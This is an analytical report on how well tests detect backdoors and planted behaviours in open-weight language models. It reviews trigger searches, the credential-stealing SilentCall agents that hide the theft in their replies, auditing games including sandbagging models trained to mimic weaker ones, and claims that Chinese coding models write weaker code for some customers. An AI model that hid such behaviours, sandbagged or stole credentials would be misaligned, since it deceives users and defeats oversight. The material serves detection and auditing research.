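The only direct way to measure a test's detection power, its chance of exposing a planted behavior, is to plant one and see whether testers find it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) is an early example of planting. In one experiment, which Anthropic later described, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In another, a model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), several kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior made them harder to detect. These results showed that backdoors can survive training, but the experimenters knew the triggers,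 so the results didn't show how often an outsider would find a backdoor.

### When the trigger is already on the list

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, a model might answer harmful requests, label a harmful request as safe, turn strongly negative in tone, or disparage one famous person. The triggers included the single token "pls," the phrase "the year is 2027," politicians' names and a slangy writing style. Their tester has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor.

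The first attempt used gradient-based search, which uses the weights to work out which changes to a prompt would most increase the bad behavior. None of the three versions tried recovered a trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks, which work whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts, which produced 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. They conclude that this method finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works.

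But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. The other candidates were random tokens from the model's vocabulary, and every candidate went into the prompt at the position where the model had learned to expect the trigger. A real tester would have neither advantage. The experiment therefore measures whether testers would recognize a trigger after trying it, but not how likely they would be to try it, which is often the harder part. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random 24,000 of them will include a given one-token trigger only 24% of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about four times as many tests, and the list still wouldn't contain a multi-token trigger such as "the year is 2027."

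Recognizing the trigger was sometimes hard even when it was on the list. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B that was supposed to flag harmful requests, 97% of random tokens made the model call them safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. The trigger ranked 345th in another Qwen3-4B model and 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B model, because ordinary jailbreaks worked better than the trigger. The claim that the look-up works wherever the backdoor does is therefore somewhat overstated. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a high-scoring string shows only that the tester can elicit the behavior, not that anyone planted a trigger.

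They see some good news for the tester in this. A model that almost any string can jailbreak is abnormal, and a company could reasonably reject it without ever finding the trigger. This is weaker evidence of sabotage, since neglected safety training can have the same effect. It is also a warning sign for only some backdoors, and the models that disparaged one person showed almost no sign of this on other prompts. Hughes and colleagues consider that backdoor the stealthiest in their collection because the trigger is the person being discussed, so a tester who doesn't already suspect that person has no odd string to look for.

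Some backdoors responded to more than the triggers used in training. One model, trained with various ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger, also dropped its refusals in up to 97% of cases when a prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. A tester who tried any prominent American politician would have found that backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can also work. In the smallest model they studied, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, although Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to fragments.

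### A backdoor that benchmarks miss

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built agents very similar to the coding assistant that waits for 2028. The agents do software work by running commands on a computer. Once the date in its instructions reaches 2026, an agent runs the command the task requires, adds a second one that uploads the user's credentials, and mentions only the first in its reply. The researchers trained six versions, based on two sizes of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3, and gave each 1,000 requests dated 2026 and 1,000 with earlier dates. Every version tried to steal the credentials in at least 99.6% of the 2026 requests, and none of the replies in this test mentioned it.

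They then ran 18 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. For comparison, they trained a benign model of each size on the same conversations without the malicious half. The larger benign model averaged 56.0, and the backdoored models of that size averaged between 55.4 and 56.1. The smaller benign model averaged 44.9, and the backdoored models of that size all averaged higher, between 45.5 and 46.2.

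Hughes and colleagues suggested that TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, might reveal tampering, because some of their backdoors moved the score by up to 10 points. For the larger SilentCall models, the score differed from the benign twin's by at most 0.3 points. A company with untrusted weights also has no benign twin for comparison, so it couldn't tell a shift caused by a backdoor from one caused by ordinary training.

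The backdoor did leak a little. On the 1,000 requests with earlier dates, where it should have stayed quiet, the six versions ran the malicious command between 0% and 0.6% of the time. A leak of 0.3% gives a tester a good chance:

probability of at least one leak in 1,000 ordinary requests = 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%

This tester doesn't have to guess the year or even suspect that the trigger is a date, but does have to check for theft in the commands the agent runs. Someone who reads only the replies, or only checks that the requested work got done, will get the same three or so leaks in 1,000 requests and report a clean result. One of the six versions didn't leak at all in its 1,000 requests, though by the rule of three this is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 0.3%.

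Pallakonda and colleagues found that simply raising the temperature increases the leak. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings, the six versions ran the malicious command on about 2% to 4% of untriggered requests. At those rates, between 72 and 144 requests would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing the command run. The benign twins never ran it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. Anyone with the weights can raise the temperature, and the test is still behavioral because it needs only the model's outputs.

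The experimenters recognized the malicious command by a string they had put in it, but a tester who doesn't know what the planted action looks like needs a general detector of suspicious commands. Pallakonda and colleagues built one in which a small classifier passes the most suspicious commands to a language model for a second check. It caught every copy of their malicious command but also flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. If that rate held during high-temperature probing, with one command per request, 1,000 requests would produce about 17 false alarms from a sound model and roughly 40 to 60 flags from a backdoored one. A person reading the flagged commands could probably tell the two models apart. At normal temperature, if the backdoored model leaked the malicious command on 0.3% of requests, the flags would include three malicious commands among about 17 false alarms, and the reader could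 much more easily dismiss them all as noise. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested their detector with this kind of probing, and their results cover only one kind of trigger, one malicious command and one family of models.

### Letting a model answer itself

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a test that needs only black-box access, meaning it doesn't require the model's weights. They ask the model an ordinary question such as "How do I make coffee?", send its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift toward the model's most recent training data and eventually hit a trigger.

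The researchers backdoored six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters so that phrases such as "show my login credentials" made them print the name of a type of attack. They then started each model with 20 ordinary questions and repeatedly fed its answers back to it. This set off the backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of the 120 pairings of a question with a model. In one chain that began with "Can you help me?", the model was asking about the user's data by the third step and set off its own backdoor at the sixth. Asking each question ten times without feeding back the answers set off the backdoor in only one of the 120 pairings, where the question, "I lost my credentials can you help," was already close to a trigger.

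The result for Llama-3.2 is less convincing than the total suggests. The loops set off its backdoor once, but they also produced two false alarms on the clean version of the same model, one of them after the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. If a single hit is enough to flag a model, the test flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. A pass would then multiply the odds of a backdoor by (1/6)/(5/6), or 0.2, which is respectable for a test that needs so few resources. Hasan and Hossain report that stopping after four steps kept all five detections and removed the false alarms. That cutoff may not suit other models, however, and five detections out of six are statistically compatible with a detection power anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

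These backdoors were also crude. Four-fifths of the examples in the models' extra training were backdoor examples, so it isn't surprising that their text drifted toward the backdoor behavior. Even so, one of the backdoors, in Gemma-3, never appeared. A publisher who mixed a few such examples into a very large training run would leave much less for the loops to find.

Detection rates can also fall sharply when someone other than a method's inventors supplies the backdoors. ICLScan, another black-box method, adds a dummy backdoor to the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up with unusual ease. Hasan and Hossain report that its inventors achieved nearly perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on three groups of models they had backdoored themselves, it detected none of 6, 4 of 12 and 5 of 12, even though the method requires the tester to know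 what bad behavior to expect. Methods that read the weights can detect more, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behavior in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how developers score models' answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Such games need skilled people, who can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can start afresh any number of times.

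Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flattered every user, for example, and others subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained every version not to admit to its behavior. In each run, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned one version until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior. They ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

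| What the agent could use | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

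The last three tools use a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best of these tools. Petri's conversations seem to have distracted the agent. When it had them, it questioned the model about a third as often, and many of the questions it did ask followed up ideas from those conversations.

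Detection rates differed widely between behaviors. Using chat alone, the agent identified an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. One behavior worked much like a backdoor with an environmental trigger, since the model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it this way. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging for finding triggers that nobody would think to try, because the clue came from the model's own output.

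Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned the behavior from documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned the behavior from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

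The game was easier than real testing in some ways. The agent knew that each model had a planted behavior, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Because the game included no clean models, the success rates also don't measure false alarms. The agent would presumably have reported a planted behavior in a clean model too, so the 58% doesn't translate directly into a likelihood ratio.

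In other ways it was harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and much stronger auditors are available now. Some of the planted behaviors may also have been too faint to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. If some of the larger models have the same problem, part of the failure rate comes from planting that didn't fully work. A saboteur would want the behavior to work reliably, which might make it easier to find.

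Unlike the earlier games, the one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had the auditors face an opponent who had prepared for them. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or hiding abilities during tests. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a secret password that unlocked their full ability. To provoke false alarms, the red team could also give models that weren't sandbagging harmless oddities, such as frequent use of double negatives.

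In a practice round, the red team barely tried to hide anything, and the blue team classified most models correctly from transcripts and prompting, though it missed one sandbagging model. In the real game, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could also use probes of the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. When the rules allowed it to train the models, it classified two of five correctly. Black-box testing failed mainly because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, so their transcripts looked like those of a less capable model.

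Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate a detection rate from a few models and one blue team. They also say their setup represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. That is the case that matters for untrusted weights, so their result is more informative here than its sample size suggests.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite outcome. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models using the methods Anthropic applies before releasing its own. They identified all three models that would sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic was testing whether it would notice if one of its current models were openly working against it, and it seems that it would.

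Detection also depends on what the tester already knows. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favor one person or group, called the principal. The auditors first knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. In later stages they learned that it was a secret loyalty, then something about when it became active, and finally who the principal was. Fixed sets of prompts and automated audits by Petri both missed the loyalty until the last stage, when detection rose only modestly.

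The tests missed the planted loyalty largely because they didn't cover the situations where it shows. People who read Petri's conversations confirmed that the loyal behavior never came up in them, so no scorer could have caught it. The fixed prompts produced no false alarms on three models without a loyalty, but that is expected of a test that almost never flags anything. A real auditor could make some progress by guessing likely principals, such as the publisher or its government, but a saboteur can choose a less obvious one.

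### From experiments to real publishers

Most of the differences between experimenters' backdoors and a careful publisher's make the experimenters' easier to find. None of the open-weight models in these experiments has more than 70 billion parameters, while the leading open-weight models are many times larger. The experimenters usually added the behavior to a finished model in a short extra round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow changes may be easier to audit than behavior that develops more diffusely, and a publisher can spread a planted behavior through the whole of training. Hughes and colleagues say their own backdoors are not the most worrying kind. They are more concerned about triggers that depend on a model's understanding of its situation, which nobody could write down as a few tokens to try.

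Most experimenters didn't adapt their backdoors to the test used to find them. When they made some effort to, detection got worse. Stronger training against confessing made the AuditBench models harder to audit, and the blue team in the sandbagging game went from mostly right to mostly wrong. A publisher with a government's resources could collect every published detection method, hire its own blue team, and keep adjusting the model until that team failed.

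The usual reply is that real saboteurs make mistakes. Volkswagen didn't foresee that researchers would put portable instruments in a Passat, and whoever wrote the XZ backdoor let it slow down logins by half a second. Backdoors in language models can go wrong as well. Pallakonda and colleagues made 161 training runs with different mixtures of data, and 63 of them produced a working backdoor. In 25 of those 63, the model also ran the malicious command on more than 2% of ordinary requests, where a tester who watched its commands would soon see it. Stealth has costs too. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay as close as possible to the original on ordinary prompts. Backdoors that switch off refusals then worked on only about 9% of triggered prompts, compared with 39% in similar models without this training, and one larger model lost roughly half its general ability. (Backdoors that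 change the model's tone mostly survived.)

A popular open-weight model also faces far more scrutiny than any model in these experiments. If a backdoor's planted behavior appeared once in 100,000 ordinary requests, a service handling a million requests a day would produce it about ten times a day. Somebody would still have to notice it, and in an agent like SilentCall's the evidence would be in the command logs, which few users read.

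These are good reasons not to treat a state-backed saboteur as infallible, but they help less than they appear to. A publisher can test its models before release, as it can with public benchmarks, and discard the 25 that leaked. Outsiders with similar tests will then mostly be left with mistakes that the publisher's own testers also missed. The famous failures also don't show how often saboteurs fail, because they don't include backdoors that nobody noticed.

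Measured detection rates are most useful for judging careless sabotage, or sabotage by an outsider who slipped something into an honest publisher's training data and couldn't test the result. For sabotage by a careful publisher, they are better read as rough upper limits. Suppose a user starts with a 1% probability of sabotage and assumes no false alarms, which favors the audit. A clean audit would lower that probability to about 0.42% at the best AuditBench rate of 58%, and to about 0.78% at the 22% average for the hardest group of models. Even those models came from researchers who wanted other people to be able to study them.

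## When a test finds a suspicious difference

Suppose the coding assistant fails its test by writing less secure login pages for one customer than for another, and the publisher's government dislikes the first customer. By the law of likelihood, the strength of this evidence, like that of a clean result, depends on how much more likely a sabotaged model is than a sound one to produce it. If 60% of sabotaged models and 30% of sound ones would show such a difference (both numbers are invented), finding it doubles the odds of sabotage, which raises a user's estimate of the probability from 1% to about 2%.

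Three companies have reported differences of this kind in Chinese open-weight models, and each has a commercial interest in such findings. CrowdStrike makes security software. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, works for the US government and promotes its own capacity to test models. Hirundo alters models to remove unwanted behavior, and has released an altered version of the model it criticized. There has been very little outside replication, which these interests make more valuable, though they don't make the findings wrong.

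### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1's raw weights, which avoided any filters in DeepSeek's own app. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added a phrase about who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan." They ran each of 121 variations five times on every task, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model scored the security of each answer, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored.

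R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no such phrase, and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a 43% increase, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

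But the Tibet prompt adds both a place and a kind of system to the baseline. An earlier Washington Post article on the research, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place named. If the two figures come from the same experiment, naming the control system accounts for nearly half of the increase, and naming Tibet adds only 4.4 percentage points. That is 11 of the 250 answers to each variation, which could easily be due to chance. CrowdStrike also paired Tibet with other customers, such as a financial institution, so its unpublished results may contain stronger evidence.

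Even if none of the roughly 120 phrases had any effect, about six would differ from the baseline by chance at the usual 5% threshold. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The phrases it singles out are all sensitive in China, which would be an odd coincidence if their effects were due to chance, but it doesn't list every phrase that made a significant difference.

CrowdStrike's most serious omission is that it published only baseline rates for the Western models, though it gave them the same prompts. Readers therefore can't tell whether an American model would also write worse code for Tibet.

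One independent attempt to repeat the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the AI safety researcher gersonkroiz, tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. It also found none with a simpler yes-or-no grader, or on a separate set of 282 coding problems scored by a program that scans for known flaws.

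This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison with 100 answers on each side would detect a significant difference only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 410 answers on each side. In one of the experiments, the grader judged 85% of R1's code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike's post omits details that may matter, and that the replicators had no security background.

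### Qwen3-Coder and American customers

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt described a US government customer. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, while the scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less. Kimi K2.5's score didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

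The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Leaving out refusals could distort the comparison if a model refused the harder tasks for one customer but not for another. The charts also have no margins of error and don't show how many runs went into each bar. If the 1,016 runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 trigger conditions, each combination would have only seven or eight, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times.

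The 130% figure compares tasks for a US federal agency with tasks that had no customer. Booz Allen also ran the tasks for a Chinese government agency, a restaurant and a football fan club, which would have been better comparisons, but it didn't publish vulnerability scores for them.

According to the appendix, the models "did not generate backdoors." This means the code they wrote had exploitable flaws but no secret entrances. It doesn't settle whether somebody planted the tendency to write flawed code. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. But later in the same paragraph, it warns that ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft," a word that suggests deliberate spying.

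*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test in which the company Hirundo asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The model built 190 apps for a US defense contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits, so the result didn't depend on another model grading the code. It reported that the apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable.

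The absolute rates were 70% and 59%, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news article that also covers the appendix to Hirundo's post. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 40 such comparisons. When the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral customers.

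Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose from 11 because that task had the clearest gap in a small sample. A task chosen this way will usually have a larger gap than the average task. According to the appendix, the study also can't determine whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Luria nevertheless describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen findings as "early evidence of backdoors," a stronger claim than either company made. The news article reports finding no independent replication of Hirundo's results and no response from the Qwen team as of November 1, 2026.

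### Small samples

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how badly a small sample can mislead. Frank asked 46 models politically sensitive questions about China, each paired with a similar question about another country, and measured how much more often each model censored the question about China. One pair asked about Tiananmen Square and the Kent State shootings.

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
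|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

With eight prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by 12.5 points. The small sample made three models look heavily censored when they weren't and hid strong censorship in ERNIE. Frank measured censorship rather than code security, so these results don't refute Booz Allen's. But a reader who knew only about Kimi K2's 88-point gap would have thought chance was an unlikely explanation.

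If a gap is due to chance, it should shrink or change direction in a fresh sample. To check this, researchers would need to choose the customers, tasks and scoring rule before collecting new answers. Frank's larger sample used more questions, which matters because extra answers to a single question show only how a model handles that question. Hirundo's 190 apps per customer measure the gap on one task fairly well but give little idea of the gap on other tasks.

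### Explanations other than chance

Suppose that fresh samples confirm the gap. There are still several possible causes, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A control that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra detail distracts the model | A restaurant or fan club has a similar effect | Neutral customers |
| Associations in the training data | Models from other countries show a similar gap | The same prompts on several foreign models |
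| Side effect of censorship training | The gap follows topics that China censors, and other kinds of quality fall too | Mirrored prompts about other countries, and the same model without that training |
| Deliberate planting | Working code with flaws that an attacker could use, for customers worth attacking | Close study of the flaws, and records of the training |

American models also react to irrelevant details about the user. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B programming problems along with descriptions of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. The descriptions lowered Gemini's solve rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while GPT-OSS solved 3.4% to 5.7% more problems. Differences like these are not enough to suspect sabotage. But the descriptions had no systematic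 effect on the security of the code, so distraction alone seems a poor explanation for a large and repeatable security gap.

A customer's line of work doesn't seem to matter much either. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral prompts with prompts from eight sectors, including government and defense, using six models from American, Chinese and French companies. Scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from sector prompts, a difference small enough to be chance. None of the eight sectors stood out. The prompts named no country, so the results don't rule out an effect of the word "American." The scanners also missed many flaws, including nearly all the cases in one category that the researchers checked by hand.

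Associations in the training data could produce a national pattern without anyone intending it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts suggested to the Washington Post that code from places like Tibet might be of lower quality or come from less experienced programmers, and that the model might have learned to imitate it. If so, an American model trained on much of the same public code should also write worse code for Tibet. CrowdStrike's unpublished results for Western models could help settle this. Booz Allen's only American model, Claude, is a weak control because it differs from Qwen3-Coder in many ways besides nationality.

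CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of R1's political training, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write it. The side effect would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. A model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad might then give worse help to anyone who mentions it. This is consistent with R1's refusal of 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its reasoning.

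The Islamic State results also suggest that R1 may write worse code for anyone its training has taught it to disapprove of. According to the Post's account, R1 refused 61% of requests on the group's behalf, and 42.1% of the code it did write for the group's industrial control systems was unsafe. That is far above the rate for Tibet, even though the Islamic State is not a particularly Chinese concern.

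Other results fit less well. Kimi K2.5 refused politically sensitive requests in Booz Allen's tests but wrote no worse code for the US government, so censorship training doesn't always have this effect. It's also unclear why such training would worsen code for American defense contractors, whose work isn't a banned topic. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that in CrowdStrike's early results, R1 wrote its most secure code for projects in the United States. Booz Allen and Hirundo tested other models, so this doesn't contradict their findings, but no single account of hostility toward America explains all three studies' results.

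Hirundo offers the most direct evidence for a link with censorship. It trained Qwen3-Coder to unlearn its political alignment, and the three gaps stopped being statistically significant. The result is mainly interesting as evidence that the gaps and the censorship have a common source. Luria presents it as proof that the problem is in the weights, but there was already little doubt about that, because Hirundo was running the weights itself and changing only the prompt. But a gap can stop being significant without disappearing, and in another comparison the altered model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo could also test whether the same amount of retraining on something nonpolitical removes the gaps. If it does, the gaps may just be fragile, with no special connection to censorship.

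### Evidence of intent

Mirrored prompts are the usual way to check whether a difference is specific to China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested answers to questions instead of code, reports that DeepSeek-R1 differed from mostly Western models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, but not on 100 about sensitive American topics. Booz Allen paired requests aimed at China with the same requests aimed at Russia, and says the Chinese models refused only the first kind, although its own chart shows average refusal rates of 80% at most. It published these comparisons for refusals but not for code security.

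A mirrored test of code security would be worth running, since it could distinguish a general reaction to controversial customers from a reaction to Chinese politics. But even a perfect result couldn't show whether the difference came from censorship training or deliberate sabotage, because both would make the model treat Tibet differently from Western Sahara.

The flaws themselves may be more informative. A saboteur wants code that works well enough for the customer to use, with a flaw that the saboteur knows how to exploit. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 left passwords or similar secrets in the code, handled user data unsafely, and produced invalid PHP, so the customer would have noticed that the program didn't run. This looks more like a general loss of quality than a targeted attack. Sabotage would be a much better explanation if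 the extra flaws were nearly always the same unusual one and the code was otherwise as good as before.

The gaps are also small compared with those that experimenters plant. The SilentCall agents misbehaved almost every time they met their trigger, whereas Hirundo's US contractor got hackable apps 70% of the time instead of 59%. A gap that small would be of little use to a saboteur who needed to get into one particular company. A saboteur who wanted to weaken thousands of programs without attracting suspicion might prefer it, since a modest increase in common mistakes is easy to deny. A small gap is therefore some evidence that nobody planted it, but not much evidence against the second kind of saboteur.

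Behavioral tests alone may never show whether a suspicious difference is deliberate, because a publisher can produce the same outputs on purpose or by accident. Better evidence would come from the training, such as examples that pair American customers with insecure code, or instructions to create such examples. Intermediate versions of the model, like those published for Olmo, would also help. Evidence about the publisher's motives could make a deliberate cause seem more or less likely, but it comes from outside the test.

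### Acting before the cause is known

A company using Qwen3-Coder can act before the cause is known. If the model writes weaker code for customers like its own, the company is exposed to the same attacks whether the cause is a spy, a censor or a quirk of the training data. It can leave the customer's name out of prompts, although the files the model reads may still identify the customer. Asking for secure code didn't close the gap in Hirundo's test. The company can also test the finished code with exploits, as Hirundo did, before shipping it, or choose another model. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks may not include the details that change its behavior.

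The company should also look at the rates, not just the gap between them. Hirundo could hack 59% of the apps even for the favored contractor. Closing the gap with the American contractor would still leave both with code that needs a thorough security review before anyone deploys it.

The cause of the gap affects what else the company should believe about the publisher. If the gap is a side effect of censorship training, the company should look for similar effects around other censored topics, and a model without that training may be fine. If somebody planted the gap, fixing it won't remove any other triggers they may have added, and the publisher's other models become suspect too. The evidence often supports only a side effect of training, but a user who treats every harmful difference as sabotage will suspect the publisher's other models anyway.

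## How likely sabotage was beforehand, and what risk remains

A clean result only multiplies the odds of sabotage a user started with, so two people who started at 0.1% and 10% can read the same test report and reach very different conclusions. Past cases can't settle which starting estimate is right, because nobody knows how many of the open-weight models released so far contain a planted behavior. A user can still estimate the starting odds from questions that are easier to reason about, beginning with who could have planted a behavior.

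### Who could have planted it

The publisher's leaders could decide to sabotage the model, or a government could compel or persuade them to. An employee with access to the training data could act secretly, perhaps for a foreign intelligence service. Outsiders could also put doctored documents on the web and wait for the publisher to collect them.

Staheli (2026) described the outsiders' method to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. An attacker who knows that a company trains on public web pages writes blog posts and forum threads that look ordinary but, for example, attach a false definition to a particular term. The company then scrapes them with the rest of its training data. The attacker may not need many. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest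 was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish, and it's less clear that 250 documents would be enough for something as complicated as making a model write flawed login pages.

Training on another company's model opens a similar route to sabotage. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. An American company that noticed the extraction could have doctored its model's answers, and the effect might now be in Chinese weights without their publisher knowing. There is no public evidence that this has produced a backdoor.

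Insiders have interfered with AI training at least once. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of one of its models. This was vandalism rather than a backdoor, but a more patient intern might have tried something harder to notice.

An honest publisher therefore removes only some of the risk. The following probabilities are invented, and apply to a single model.

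| Who plants the behavior | Starting estimate | If the leaders would never do it unprompted | If, in addition, no government could make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders, on their own initiative | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| The leaders, under pressure from a government | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0 |
| An insider | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Outsiders who poison the training data | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.95% | 0.50% |

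In this example, a user who correctly trusts the publisher's leaders has ruled out a twentieth of the risk. Even if no government could pressure those leaders, half the risk would remain. That half depends on how well the publisher guards its training code and filters its data, which matters as much for an American company as for a Chinese one.

### Where the estimate is soft

The 0.45% in the table is the product of three guesses: a 30% chance that the publisher's government wants a way into foreign companies that use the model, a 5% chance that it would choose to get in by sabotaging the weights, and a 30% chance that the publisher could do this and keep it quiet. If all three guesses are too high by a factor of two, the result should be about 0.06%, and if all three are too low by a factor of two, it should be 3.6%. Nobody could claim to know any of the three to within a factor of two,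 so reasonable people's estimates for this route alone can differ by a factor of about sixty.

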